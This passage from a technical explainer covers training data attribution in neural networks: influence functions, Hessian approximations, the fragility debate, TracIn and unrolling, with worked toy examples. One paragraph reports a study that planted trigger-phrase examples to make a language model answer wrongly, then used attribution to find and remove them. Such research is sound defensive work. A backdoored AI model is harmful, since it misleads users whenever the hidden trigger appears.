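| Change to the data | Removal; 100 times as much extra weight | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Training process | One step; five steps | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Training process | One step; re-optimization | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The clothing-picture results are strong evidence that two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Just measuring the raw score of the correct class instead of the loss reordered much of the list. The comparison in the last row is less controlled than the others because it changes more than the training process: the re-optimization scores also describe an infinitely small change in weight.

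The near-zero agreement between removal and reweighting on CIFAR-10 is also hard to interpret. The two scores had the same sign for only 5 to 11 percent of the examples, far below the 50 percent expected by chance. Training the network further may have shifted its loss in one direction regardless of which example was removed.

Approximation errors also occur. When Li and colleagues kept the specification fixed and compared estimates with precise calculations, the rankings generally agreed less as the change to the model grew. This kind of disagreement does reveal a mistake, but only a comparison within one specification can detect it.

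The choice of behavior also affected which harmful examples they found in language models. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 science questions with explanations and answers. In 500 examples the answer was wrong, and in another 500 the explanation belonged to a different question. They scored each method on a scale where 1 means it ranked all the corrupted examples first and about 0.1 is chance. For finding wrong answers, measures based on the answer scored between 0.64 and 0.94, while the loss on the explanation scored at most 0.13. For finding wrong explanations, one method scored 0.60 using the loss on the explanation and 0.24 using the answer.

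In a second test, 500 of the 5,000 training examples taught the model to answer wrongly when a certain phrase appeared in a certain context. The model then did so 81 percent of the time. Li and colleagues removed the 500 examples that one method ranked highest and retrained the model. When the method measured the score of the wrong answer, the rate fell to 5 percent, about as low as after removing exactly the harmful examples. When it measured the loss on the whole response, the rate fell only to 56 percent on average. Measuring the wrong answer's score identified a real cause of the behavior, since the wrong answers nearly disappeared after retraining.

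### Matching the everyday question

Someone who asks "why did it say that?" has not chosen a specification, but the question helps narrow the choice. It is about the answer's content, so the loss on a whole response is often a poor choice of behavior. It also usually implies an alternative. A person who asks why the network called a pen a "keyboard" wants to know why it didn't say "ballpoint pen", so the margin between those two answers is a good choice.

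The question is also about one particular model. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) object in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* that Shapley values based on retraining are the same for every model that a training procedure might produce. If only 3 of 50 seeds produce a network that predicts "keyboard", an average over seeds mostly describes the other 47 networks. An average is useful to a developer who wants to know whether a new dataset would prevent such mistakes.

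Asking why a model gave an answer doesn't specify which change to the data to consider. A developer who wants to correct the answer needs a group of examples whose removal would change it, preferably a small one. A company that pays people for their data needs shares that add up to the total, which favors Shapley values. Someone who only wants to know what happened may need neither such a group nor such shares.

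Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. The bottle would have broken even if Suzy had not thrown, yet most people would say that Suzy broke it and Billy did not.

The same thing can happen in training. Suppose the model $f(x) = wx$ starts at $w = 0$ and trains with a learning rate of 1 on two copies of an example with input 1 and answer 1. The first copy moves $w$ to 1, where the error is zero, so the second copy changes nothing. But either copy alone would have moved $w$ to 1, so both have a leave-one-out effect of 0 and a Shapley value of 1/2. Only a method that follows the order of the training steps can distinguish them.

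People ask which training data led to a prediction for different reasons, so no single specification fits the question. When someone wants to correct a wrong answer, the closest match is probably to remove groups of examples, repeat the model's own training run, and measure the margin between the given and the expected answer. That would take a great deal of retraining, so researchers often use the effect of slightly reweighting examples instead.

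## Influence functions and what they estimate in overparameterized networks

An influence function can be computed from only the trained model and its training data. The mathematics is sound for ordinary regression, but overparameterized networks violate most of its assumptions, and researchers have disagreed since 2020 about what the resulting numbers mean.

### From one example's weight to the prediction

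Let $L(z, \theta)$ be the loss on training example $z$ of a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $J(\theta)$ be the average loss over all $n$ training examples. Suppose training has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize $J$. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, so that training minimizes $J(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z, \theta)$ instead, and call the new best parameters $\theta_\varepsilon$. The slope is zero at a minimum, so

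$$\nabla J(\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z, \theta_\varepsilon) = 0.$$

This equation holds for every small $\varepsilon$, which means that the left side stays at zero as $\varepsilon$ changes, and so its derivative is zero too. Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ and then setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives

$$H \, \frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

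Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$, which describes how the loss curves around $\hat\theta$. The gradient $\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$ measures how the example's loss changes with the parameters, and the inverse Hessian converts that gradient into a change in the parameters. The parameters move a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat, but hardly move in directions where it curves steeply, because even a small movement there would make the loss on the other examples much worse.

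Each example has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so removing one means setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$. If $B_q$ is the behavior of interest on the query, such as the score for "keyboard", the chain rule gives the influence function:

$$B_q(\text{without } z) - B_q(\text{with } z) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla B_q(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

Papers differ on the sign of the influence. Koh and Liang report the effect of adding weight to the example, which puts a minus sign in front of the formula. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes this difference and uses the effect of removal, as the formula above does. A positive value then means that removing the example is estimated to raise $B_q$, so the example was helpful if $B_q$ is the loss on the query, but held the score down if $B_q$ is the score for "keyboard".

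The formula helps when searching a whole dataset because the product of $H^{-1}$ and the query's gradient is the same for every training example, so it has to be computed only once per query. Each training example then requires only its own gradient and an inner product.

### The mean of 1, 2 and 6

When a model with a single parameter $\theta$ is fit to the data 1, 2 and 6 with the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$, the best value of $\theta$ is the mean, 3. At that value, the slope of the loss on the 6 is $3 - 6 = -3$. The loss on every example has a curvature of 1, so $H = 1$. The influence function formula estimates that removing the 6 changes $\theta$ by $\frac{1}{3} \times 1 \times (-3) = -1$, from 3 to 2. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5.

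The estimate has the right direction, but the change is a third too small. In this model we can write down the exact minimum for any extra weight on the 6:

$$\theta_\varepsilon = \frac{3 + 6\varepsilon}{1 + \varepsilon}.$$

Its slope at $\varepsilon = 0$ is 3, and the formula extends that slope in a straight line to $\varepsilon = -\frac{1}{3}$. The true curve bends away from the line because removing the 6 also removes its share of the loss's curvature, so the minimum moves further than the formula predicts. Koh and Liang's derivation leaves this out because it keeps only terms proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the lost curvature contributes terms in $\varepsilon^2$ and higher.

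With one parameter and squared loss, the exact change is the estimate divided by $1 - h$, where $h$ is the removed example's share of the total curvature. For the 6, $h$ is 1/3, so the exact change is $-1/(2/3) = -1.5$. In the model $f(x) = wx$ with training inputs 2 and 1, the example at 2 contributes four fifths of the curvature. Removing it raises the prediction at $x = 5$ by 4, but the estimate is only 0.8. For the example at 1, which contributes one fifth, the estimate is −0.8 and the true change is −1. With a million examples of similar importance, each share would be about a millionth and the error in the estimate would be negligible.

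### The first tests on neural networks

Koh and Liang began with a model that satisfies the assumptions, a logistic regression that recognized handwritten digits from MNIST. It had 7,840 parameters and was trained on 55,000 images. They chose a test image that the model got wrong, took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on its loss, and retrained the model without each of them, one at a time. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes.

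Koh and Liang then tried a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters. It had not reached a minimum after 500,000 training steps, but the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86 among the 100 most influential training images. This result did much to convince people that influence functions work for neural networks. However, the network had fewer parameters than training images, so it was hardly overparameterized. Koh and Liang also measured the actual changes by training from the finished weights for another 30,000 steps instead of retraining from scratch.

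They also used the estimates to find out why a model made errors. They trained it to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital, after deleting from the training data most of the children who had not returned. This left four children, three of whom had returned, and the model misjudged many children in the test data. The problem was not obvious from the coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child. But for one misjudged child, each of the four training children had an estimated influence 30 to 40 times that of the next most influential patient.

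In another test, they compared two classifiers that both recognized a photograph of a fish. One was a large image network in which they retrained only the last layer. Some of the most helpful training images for this model showed dogs, which a search for similar pictures would probably have missed. Like the hospital model, it amounts to a logistic regression, so the theory holds for the models in two of the most persuasive demonstrations.

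### What overparameterization breaks

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, that there is only one, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. The two-weight model, with its single training example at $(1, 2)$, has a whole line of minima. Its Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The loss is flat along $(2, -1)$, so its curvature in that direction is zero. The Hessian is therefore singular, meaning it has no inverse, and the influence formula would require dividing by zero.

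Ignoring the flat direction avoids the division but makes the estimated influence zero. The trained model fits its only training example exactly, so the gradient of the loss on that example is zero. An estimate of zero means that removing the example would change nothing, but the example raises the prediction for the query $(1, 0)$ by 1.

The formula is a correct derivative even here. If we cut the example's weight by 99 percent, gradient descent from $(0, 0)$ still ends at $(1, 2)$, though it needs more than a hundred times as many steps to get equally close. The endpoint changes only when the weight reaches zero, so a derivative taken at full weight does not reflect the change. Large classifiers usually minimize cross-entropy, which never quite reaches zero, so their gradients are small instead of zero. The estimate then divides small gradients by small curvatures, which makes it sensitive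 to both.

Developers also often stop training before it reaches a minimum, to save computation or avoid overfitting. Suppose that training on 1, 2 and 6 stopped at $\theta = 2$ instead of 3. Retraining to the end without the 6 gives 1.5, a change of −0.5. This combines an increase of 1 from finishing training on all three numbers with a decrease of 1.5 from removing the 6. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that training typically stops before large networks reach a minimum, at points where the Hessian may be singular or have negative curvature in some directions, so the original formula is undefined.

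### Damping and the Gauss-Newton matrix

Researchers repair the formula in two steps. Damping adds a small positive number $\lambda$ to every entry on the Hessian's diagonal. In a direction with curvature $h$, the formula then divides the gradient by $h + \lambda$ instead of $h$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, this is what happens to the multiplier:

| Curvature in a direction | Multiplier without damping | Multiplier with damping |
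|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 0 | undefined | 100 |

Damping sharply limits movement in flat directions and hardly affects it in steep ones. It is equivalent to adding a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \hat\theta\rVert^2$ for moving away from the current parameters. This changes what the formula estimates, because it now describes models that have to stay close to the existing one. The researcher decides how close by choosing $\lambda$. Koh and Liang used $\lambda = 0.01$ for their convolutional network, and *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) treats $\lambda$ as a setting to tune.

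A small amount of damping does not help if the curvature is strongly negative. The other repair therefore replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which never has negative curvature for the usual losses. For a model with one parameter $w$ and output $f(w)$, and a loss $\ell$ that depends on the output, the second derivative is

$$\frac{d^2 \ell}{dw^2} = \ell''(f)\,(f')^2 + \ell'(f)\, f''.$$

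The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps only the part of the curvature with $(f')^2$. That part cannot be negative if the loss is convex in the output, as squared error and cross-entropy are. For example, if the model is $f(w) = w^2$, the correct answer is 1 and the loss is half the squared error, then at $w = 0.5$ the kept part is 1 and the dropped part is −1.5, so the true curvature is −0.5. At $w = 1$, the model's output is correct and the dropped part is zero, so the Gauss-Newton and true curvatures are both 4. The Gauss-Newton matrix is therefore most accurate for a model that fits its training data well.

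Even the Gauss-Newton matrix is singular when a network has more parameters than training outputs, since each output can add curvature in only one direction, so it needs damping too. According to *LoRIF*, the damped Gauss-Newton matrix has become the usual choice in recent work, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses it for language models.

### Making the calculation affordable

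A ResNet-50 has about 25.5 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 650 trillion entries. Nobody can store that matrix conveniently, let alone invert it. Koh and Liang used methods that never write it down. They multiply the Hessian by a vector, which costs little more than computing a gradient, and improve an estimate of the answer step by step. One such method uses the series

$$\frac{1}{a} = 1 + (1 - a) + (1 - a)^2 + \dots$$

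with the matrix in place of the number $a$. If $a$ is 0.5, ten terms are enough to come close to the answer, 2. If $a$ is 0.001, the answer is 1,000, but a thousand terms add up to only about 632. Nearly flat directions therefore need thousands of steps, and stopping early has much the same effect as extra damping. The procedure also has to start again for each new query.

For large models, researchers often use Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature (K-FAC), which simplifies the Gauss-Newton matrix enough to invert it directly. K-FAC ignores interactions between layers, so each layer has its own block. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and its block still has a trillion entries. K-FAC replaces the block with two matrices of a million entries each. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the gradients at its outputs.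 Inverting these two matrices gives the inverse of the approximated block.

K-FAC's approximation assumes that a weight's input $a$ is independent of the gradient $s$ at the neuron it feeds. The weight's gradient is $as$, and for common losses its Gauss-Newton curvature is the average of $a^2 s^2$ over the data, with $s$ calculated for answers drawn from the model's own predictions. K-FAC instead multiplies the average of $a^2$ by the average of $s^2$. Suppose $a$ and $s$ each take the values 0 and 1 equally often. K-FAC always gives a curvature of 1/4, but the true curvature is 1/2 if they are 1 at the same times and 0 if they are never 1 together.

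Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC) keeps the directions that K-FAC finds and measures the average squared gradient along each. In the example with one weight, it gives the correct 1/2 and 0. With many weights, it corrects the amount of curvature in each direction but not the directions. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) derives a bound on EK-FAC's error that depends only on how well it estimates these amounts, but the derivation assumes the directions are right.

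A full search still needs a gradient for every training example. Storing a ResNet-50's gradients for all 1.28 million ImageNet training images would take about 130 terabytes at 32-bit precision. *LoRIF* describes these gradients as a separate bottleneck, which a better way of inverting the Hessian does not remove.

### The fragility dispute

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested the estimates on a range of networks, starting with ones small enough to calculate the exact Hessian. These were trained on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements. With weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, the estimated influences had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the results of retraining. Without it, the Hessian was singular and the correlation fell to 0.51. Widening a network from 8 to 50 neurons reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and depth also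 made the estimates worse. Since they used the exact Hessian, errors in approximating it cannot explain these results.

Influence estimates were often worse for larger networks. On MNIST, with weight decay and the highest-loss test image, the rank correlation was 0.87 for a small convolutional network and 0.22 for a ResNet-50. But on CIFAR-10, some deep networks scored above 0.6, and a few did better without weight decay than with it. These figures come from only one or two test images for each network, and the correlation depended heavily on which image Basu and colleagues chose.

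They also doubted the measurements they were using to check the estimates. On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15. But training the original network for two more passes through all the data, without removing anything, changed the loss on one of the two test images by 0.68. Removing one photograph among 1.2 million is unlikely to have so large an effect. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined the experiments and the procedures for validating influence functions in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*. According to Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, the 2023 paper attributed part of the fragility to the design of the evaluation.

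Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that the estimates are accurate answers to a different question. They divided the difference between an influence estimate and the result of retraining into five parts:

- **Warm start:** the formula describes a change from the finished weights, while retraining starts from the original ones.
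- **Proximity:** damping penalizes movement away from the finished weights.
- **Non-convergence:** retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.
- **Linearization:** the formula follows a straight line, as it did from 3 to 2 in the example of the mean.
- **Solver error:** the calculation with the inverse Hessian is only approximate.

For neural networks, warm start, proximity and non-convergence accounted for most of the difference. Bae and colleagues therefore defined a quantity that includes all three, the proximal Bregman response. If $\theta^s$ is the parameters at which training stopped, it is the model that minimizes

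$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(f(\theta, x_i),\, f(\theta^s, x_i)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{n} L(z, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^s\rVert^2.$$

The sum penalizes changes to the model's outputs on the training data. $D_i$ is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at the new output lies above a straight-line extrapolation from the old output. When the loss is half the squared error, $D_i$ is half the squared distance between the two outputs, which is the same loss with the old outputs as targets. The middle term rewards a higher loss on example $z$, and the last term keeps the parameters close to $\theta^s$. Together, the terms favor a model that does worse on $z$ while otherwise changing as little as possible.

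Bae and colleagues removed random training examples from MNIST, 20 for each network, and correlated the estimated changes in test loss with three alternatives.

| Network | Retraining from the original weights | Further training from the finished weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
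| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The correlations in the last column are impressive, but we should expect them to be high because the influence function is a linear approximation to the proximal Bregman response. The two differ only through linearization and solver error. The correlations show that these errors are usually small, but they don't show whether the response is worth knowing.

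For the numbers 1, 2 and 6, with training stopped at $\theta = 2$ and no damping, the proximal Bregman response to removing the 6 is $\theta = 0$, which is below all three numbers and is not what training on 1 and 2 would produce. This happens because the calculation uses the current value, 2, as the target for all three examples and then moves $\theta$ away from 6. For the two-weight model that fits its only example exactly, the response with damping is no change. The proximal Bregman response measures how sensitive the finished model is to an example, not what the model would have been without it.

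Bae and colleagues argue that this is enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabeled examples, and that leaving out the effect of longer training is an advantage. Their view is now widely accepted. *Steering by Influence* treats the damped Gauss-Newton formula as an exact influence on the proximal Bregman response, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) judges estimates for groups of examples against that response instead of against retraining. I think Bae and colleagues successfully defend the arithmetic but give up the claim that made influence functions attractive as explanations. Someone who asks which photographs caused the "keyboard" answer wants to know what the model would have answered if it had been trained without them.

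### A shift in many possible models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer a defense that brings retraining back. They treat each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models. On their account, influence functions estimate how removing an example shifts this distribution. To approximate the models that training without $z$ could produce, one takes many models trained on all the data and moves each of them by its own estimated parameter change:

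$$\theta \;\to\; \theta + \frac{1}{n} H^{+} \nabla L(z, \theta).$$

$H^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts the Hessian in the curved directions and is zero along the flat ones. The moved models should resemble the retrained ones as a group, even if no individual model matches the one retrained from the same seed.

One of the paper's two mathematical results concerns unrolling, which finds an example's effect by differentiating through the recorded steps of training. The paper proves that, as training continues, the effect found this way approaches the influence function plus a component in the flat directions. The proof assumes that the losses are smooth, the weights stay bounded, the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, and the run settles at a minimum. At that minimum, the example's gradient must not point along flat directions, and nonzero curvatures must be bounded away from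 zero. Smooth gradient descent from nearby points must also reach a minimum quickly enough.

These conditions are much weaker than the original ones, because they allow many minima and a singular Hessian. But real training runs often stop early, and large networks may well have curvatures close to zero. The result also doesn't cover the component in the flat directions, which depends on the history of the run. In a small network that predicted the strength of concrete, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that this component barely affected the predictions, and that the two estimates had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training.

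The other result assumes that the trained weights follow a Boltzmann distribution, which makes weights with lower loss more likely. As the distribution concentrates on the best weights, influence functions give the best small shift from the models trained on all the data to those trained with slightly less weight on the example. One condition is that the example's loss is the same for all the best weights, which holds when they fit the data exactly because the loss is then zero. However, the result only covers slightly reducing the example's weight. In the two-weight model, that had no effect, but removing the example completely did.

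The distributional view also explains why tests that remove one example so often fail. Suppose a query's score varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 1, and removing an example lowers the average by 0.05. Detecting this with reasonable confidence would take about 3,200 training runs with the example and 3,200 without it. A single pair of runs would show almost nothing but noise. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the correlation between estimates from unrolling and the results of removing single examples was close to zero for individual models but clearly positive after averaging over seeds.

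Retraining with the same seed does not isolate the effect of removing one example, because the removal shifts later examples into different batches, and small changes early in training can lead to a very different minimum. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained image networks on CIFAR-10 and deleted the 5,000 training images that influence functions estimated to be most harmful. Choosing the images from estimates averaged over ten seeds improved accuracy more than choosing them separately for each seed and retraining with that seed.

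The evidence therefore supports using the estimates to describe what a training procedure tends to produce. Like any average over seeds, they may show little about a single network's answer of "keyboard".

### Whether a better Hessian helps

If the formula's assumptions fail, calculating the inverse Hessian more accurately might not help. Two papers from 2025 tested whether it does using the linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. Both used subsets containing half of the training examples and averaged over seeds, so the score measures how well a method predicts the average effect of removing large groups, not the effect of a single example on a single model.

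Hong and colleagues trained small networks on 1,617 images of digits and retrained about 5,000 times for each setting. More accurate curvature generally gave better scores. The exact Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix did best, followed by the Gauss-Newton matrix without interactions between layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. The differences were smaller near the end of training.

The largest error in the curvature did not always lower the score the most. In an eight-layer network, after ten passes through the data, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix caused less than 4 percent of the total error but 72 percent of the drop in the score. After 1,000 passes, it caused only 5 percent of the drop, while ignoring interactions between layers caused 47 percent. Hong and colleagues also found that the directions used by K-FAC and EK-FAC became less accurate in deeper networks. They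 caution that the results may not carry over to larger networks or other designs. In small language models, Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear benefit from using EK-FAC instead of K-FAC.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, combined the two ways of calculating the inverse. Their method, ASTRA, starts from the EK-FAC answer and improves it with a few hundred steps of the iterative method. It scored around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging over models trained with different seeds often raised this to 0.6. For a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, the averaged version reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC, which makes extra simplifying assumptions about convolutional layers. Influence functions therefore seemed to fail partly because they were calculated inaccurately.

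Wang and colleagues also found that, in networks trained on images of digits and clothing, the scores fell substantially when they kept only the directions with high curvature. Nearly flat directions thus carry much of the information about what retraining would do. Iterative methods converge most slowly in these directions, and damping changes the answer most there, so the choice of $\lambda$ can determine which training examples appear influential.

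## Tracing a prediction through the training run, and predicting the result of retraining

Influence functions use the finished model but not the training steps that produced it. A developer who recorded the run can easily calculate how each training example changed the prediction at each step, because every gradient descent step is a sum with one term per example. The terms add up to the final prediction, but they do not give the prediction the model would have made without a particular example. To find that out without retraining for every example, researchers either follow an example's effect through the later steps or learn from a sample of retrained models.

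### One step as a sum over training examples

Let $f(q)$ be the model's output for the query $q$, and let $\ell'_i$ be the slope of the loss on training example $i$ with respect to the model's output. For half the squared error, this slope is the prediction minus the correct answer. If training minimizes the sum of the losses, one step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the query's output by

$$\Delta f(q) \approx -\eta \sum_i \ell'_i \, K(q, x_i), \qquad K(q, x_i) = \nabla f(q) \cdot \nabla f(x_i).$$

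$K$ is the gradient kernel, the inner product of the model's output gradients at two inputs. It measures how much a training step on one input moves the output on the other. If the two outputs depend on entirely different weights, the kernel is zero and the step has no effect on the other output.

For the model $f(x) = wx$, the gradient with respect to $w$ is $x$, so the kernel between the training input 2 and the query 5 is 2 × 5 = 10. In the first step of the earlier example, the error was −4 and the learning rate was 0.1. The prediction at 5 therefore rose by 0.1 × 4 × 10 = 4, from 5 to 9.

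Adding up all the steps gives the final prediction as the starting prediction plus one contribution per training example:

$$f_{\text{final}}(q) \approx f_{\text{start}}(q) + \sum_i \Big( -\sum_t \eta_t \, \ell'_{i,t} \, K_t(q, x_i) \Big).$$

*Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) derives this sum for steps of ordinary size. The error is at most proportional to the sum of the squared learning rates, and it is zero for linear models because their gradients do not depend on the weights.

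A linear model with three weights shows how the contributions build up. The weights start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.2. The first training example has input $(1, 0, 1)$ and answer 3, and the second has input $(0, 1, 1)$ and answer 0. The query is $(1, 1, 0)$, and its kernel with each example is 1. Training proceeds as follows.

| Step | Error on first example | Error on second example | First example's contribution | Second example's contribution | Query prediction after the step |
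|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 0 | +0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 2 | −1.80 | +0.60 | +0.36 | −0.12 | 0.84 |
| 3 | −1.20 | +0.72 | +0.24 | −0.14 | 0.94 |
| Total over all steps | | | +2 | −1 | 1 |

The first example contributed 2 and the second contributed −1, which sum exactly to the final prediction of 1. If we remove the first example and retrain, the model predicts 0, a drop of 1 rather than 2. If we remove the second instead, it predicts 1.5, a rise of 0.5 rather than 1.

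The difference arises because each example's contribution depends on the other example. The model initially gave the right answer for the second example, which contributed only because training on the first raised the weight they share and created an error. Removing the first example therefore removes both contributions. If the second is removed instead, nothing pulls the shared weight back down, so the first example contributes 1.5 instead of 2.

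### Are trained networks kernel machines?

The sum over training examples resembles an older kind of model called a kernel machine, which predicts

$$b + \sum_i a_i \, k(q, x_i).$$

Here $k$ measures the similarity of two inputs, and $b$ and the $a_i$ are constants. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) showed that gradient descent with very small steps gives a formula of this form. The similarity measure is the path kernel, the gradient kernel summed over the training run. Domingos concluded that deep networks are approximately equivalent to a method that "simply memorizes the data" and compares new inputs with it, and that this makes their weights much easier to interpret.

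The formula is correct, but it resembles a kernel machine less than it appears to. The coefficient $a_i$ is an average of the example's loss slope, weighted by the example's kernel with the query, and $b$ is the untrained network's output for the query, so both change from query to query. Domingos acknowledges this. Courtois and colleagues observe that only the network's rate of change at each moment is exactly a kernel machine.

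The path kernel's dependence on the path that training takes is a more serious problem for explanation. An ordinary kernel machine usually uses a similarity measure chosen before training, which can compare two photographs directly. Calculating the path kernel requires training the network, and removing one photograph from the training set can change the measured similarity between all the others.

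The formula also does not show that a network merely compares inputs with memorized examples. Courtois and colleagues trained networks to fill in the cells between each pair of marks in a row of 128 cells. One carefully designed network learned the correct rule from rows with 10 marks and made almost no errors on rows with 20. A slight change to its design stopped it from finding the rule. The sum over training examples describes both networks equally well, although only one learned a rule that works beyond the training data.

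### Exact versions of the sum

The approximation error comes from using the query's gradient at the start of each step, although the gradient changes as the weights move. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) removes the error by averaging the query's gradient along a straight line from the old weights to the new ones. Suppose the output is $w^2$ and a step takes $w$ from 1 to 1.5. The gradient at the start is 2, which predicts a change of 2 × 0.5 = 1. The average gradient along the line is 2.5, which gives the true change, 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25.

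For classifiers trained with cross-entropy, Bell and colleagues also obtain constant coefficients. They treat the network's log-probabilities as its outputs, so the loss slope for the correct class is always −1. The example's contributions still shrink as the network learns it, but the kernel now accounts for the shrinking. The kernel therefore contains nearly everything of interest, but it is not easy to interpret. In a small test with three classes of points, its values did not follow the distance between training points and the query. They concluded that most contributions reflect an overall change in the network's internal representation.

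Even when the training examples' contributions add up exactly to the change in output, there can be more than one way to divide the credit among them. Bell and colleagues point out that a path from the old weights to the new ones that changes one weight at a time is as valid as a straight line. Suppose the output is $w_1 w_2$, and in one step one training example raises $w_1$ from 1 to 2 while another raises $w_2$ from 1 to 2, so the output rises from 1 to 4. Along the straight line, each example contributes 1.5. If $w_1$ changes first, the first example contributes 1 and the second contributes 2. Both divisions add up to 3, and nothing in the training run gives a reason to prefer one over the other.

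Real training also uses random batches and more complicated optimizers. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends Domingos's formula to the expected output of a network trained on random batches. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact sum for a single run with AdamW, the standard optimizer for large models. AdamW uses a running average of past gradients, so an example keeps contributing to the updates after its batch has passed. It also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which adds a term to the sum that doesn't come from any training example.

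Eichin and colleagues tested the sum on three small networks. The sum reproduced every classification when they averaged the query's gradient over 100 points along each step. With 10 points, it reproduced only 75 percent of the answers of a network that had learned addition modulo 113. In the last phase of that network's training, the shrinking of the weights affected the predictions more than the training examples did, which a list of influential examples would not show.

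The sum can also be split by weight and by step, but a full table would need an entry for every combination of example, weight and step. Eichin and colleagues had 37 versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, saved during training. They simulated one update to each version on newly sampled text and decomposed the resulting changes in loss. The sums were very accurate for these simulated updates, but they did not explain the steps that had produced the model.

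### TracIn and unrolling

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, approximates the sum with less computation by using a few saved checkpoints (copies of the weights during training) instead of every step. At each checkpoint, it takes the inner product of the loss gradients for the training example and the query and multiplies it by the learning rate. It then adds the results across checkpoints. This requires one gradient per training example per checkpoint, but no Hessian or retraining.

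TracIn's result depends on which checkpoints the developer saved. In the three-weight model, the second example's error is zero at the start, so a checkpoint saved there would give that example no influence. Like the full sum, TracIn counts an example's immediate effect at a step and ignores how that effect changes later steps.

Unrolling includes those responses by differentiating through the recorded steps of training. Suppose training in the three-weight model stops after two steps, when the query prediction is 0.84. In the first step, the first example raised the prediction by 0.60. This reduced the first example's remaining error, so it contributed 0.24 less in the second step than it otherwise would have. It also created an error on the second example, which lowered the prediction by 0.12. These two effects leave 0.24 of the original 0.60. Adding the first example's direct contribution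 of 0.36 in the second step gives a total influence of 0.60, compared with 0.96 in the direct sum.

For a general model trained by gradient descent on batches, omitting example $i$ from step $t$ changes the final weights by approximately

$$\Big[ \prod_{s > t} (I - \eta_s H_s) \Big] \, \eta_t \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t),$$

where $H_s$ is the Hessian of the loss on the batch at step $s$ and the later steps apply in order. In a direction with curvature $h$, each later step multiplies the effect by $1 - \eta h$. An early effect in a steep direction fades quickly, while one in a flat direction can last until the end of training.

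The calculation is exact for the three-weight model when we omit the first example from only one of the two steps. Omitting it from both lowers the prediction by 0.84, more than the estimated 0.60, because training on the example in the second step would have reversed part of the drop caused by omitting it from the first. If training continues to an exact fit, the unrolled influence of both examples falls to zero, as an influence function's estimate does.

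Exact unrolling needs the weights at every step and many calculations with the Hessian. SOURCE, which Bae, Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each. In a direction with curvature $h$, a segment of $k$ steps then multiplies an example's gradient by

$$\frac{1 - e^{-\eta k h}}{h}.$$

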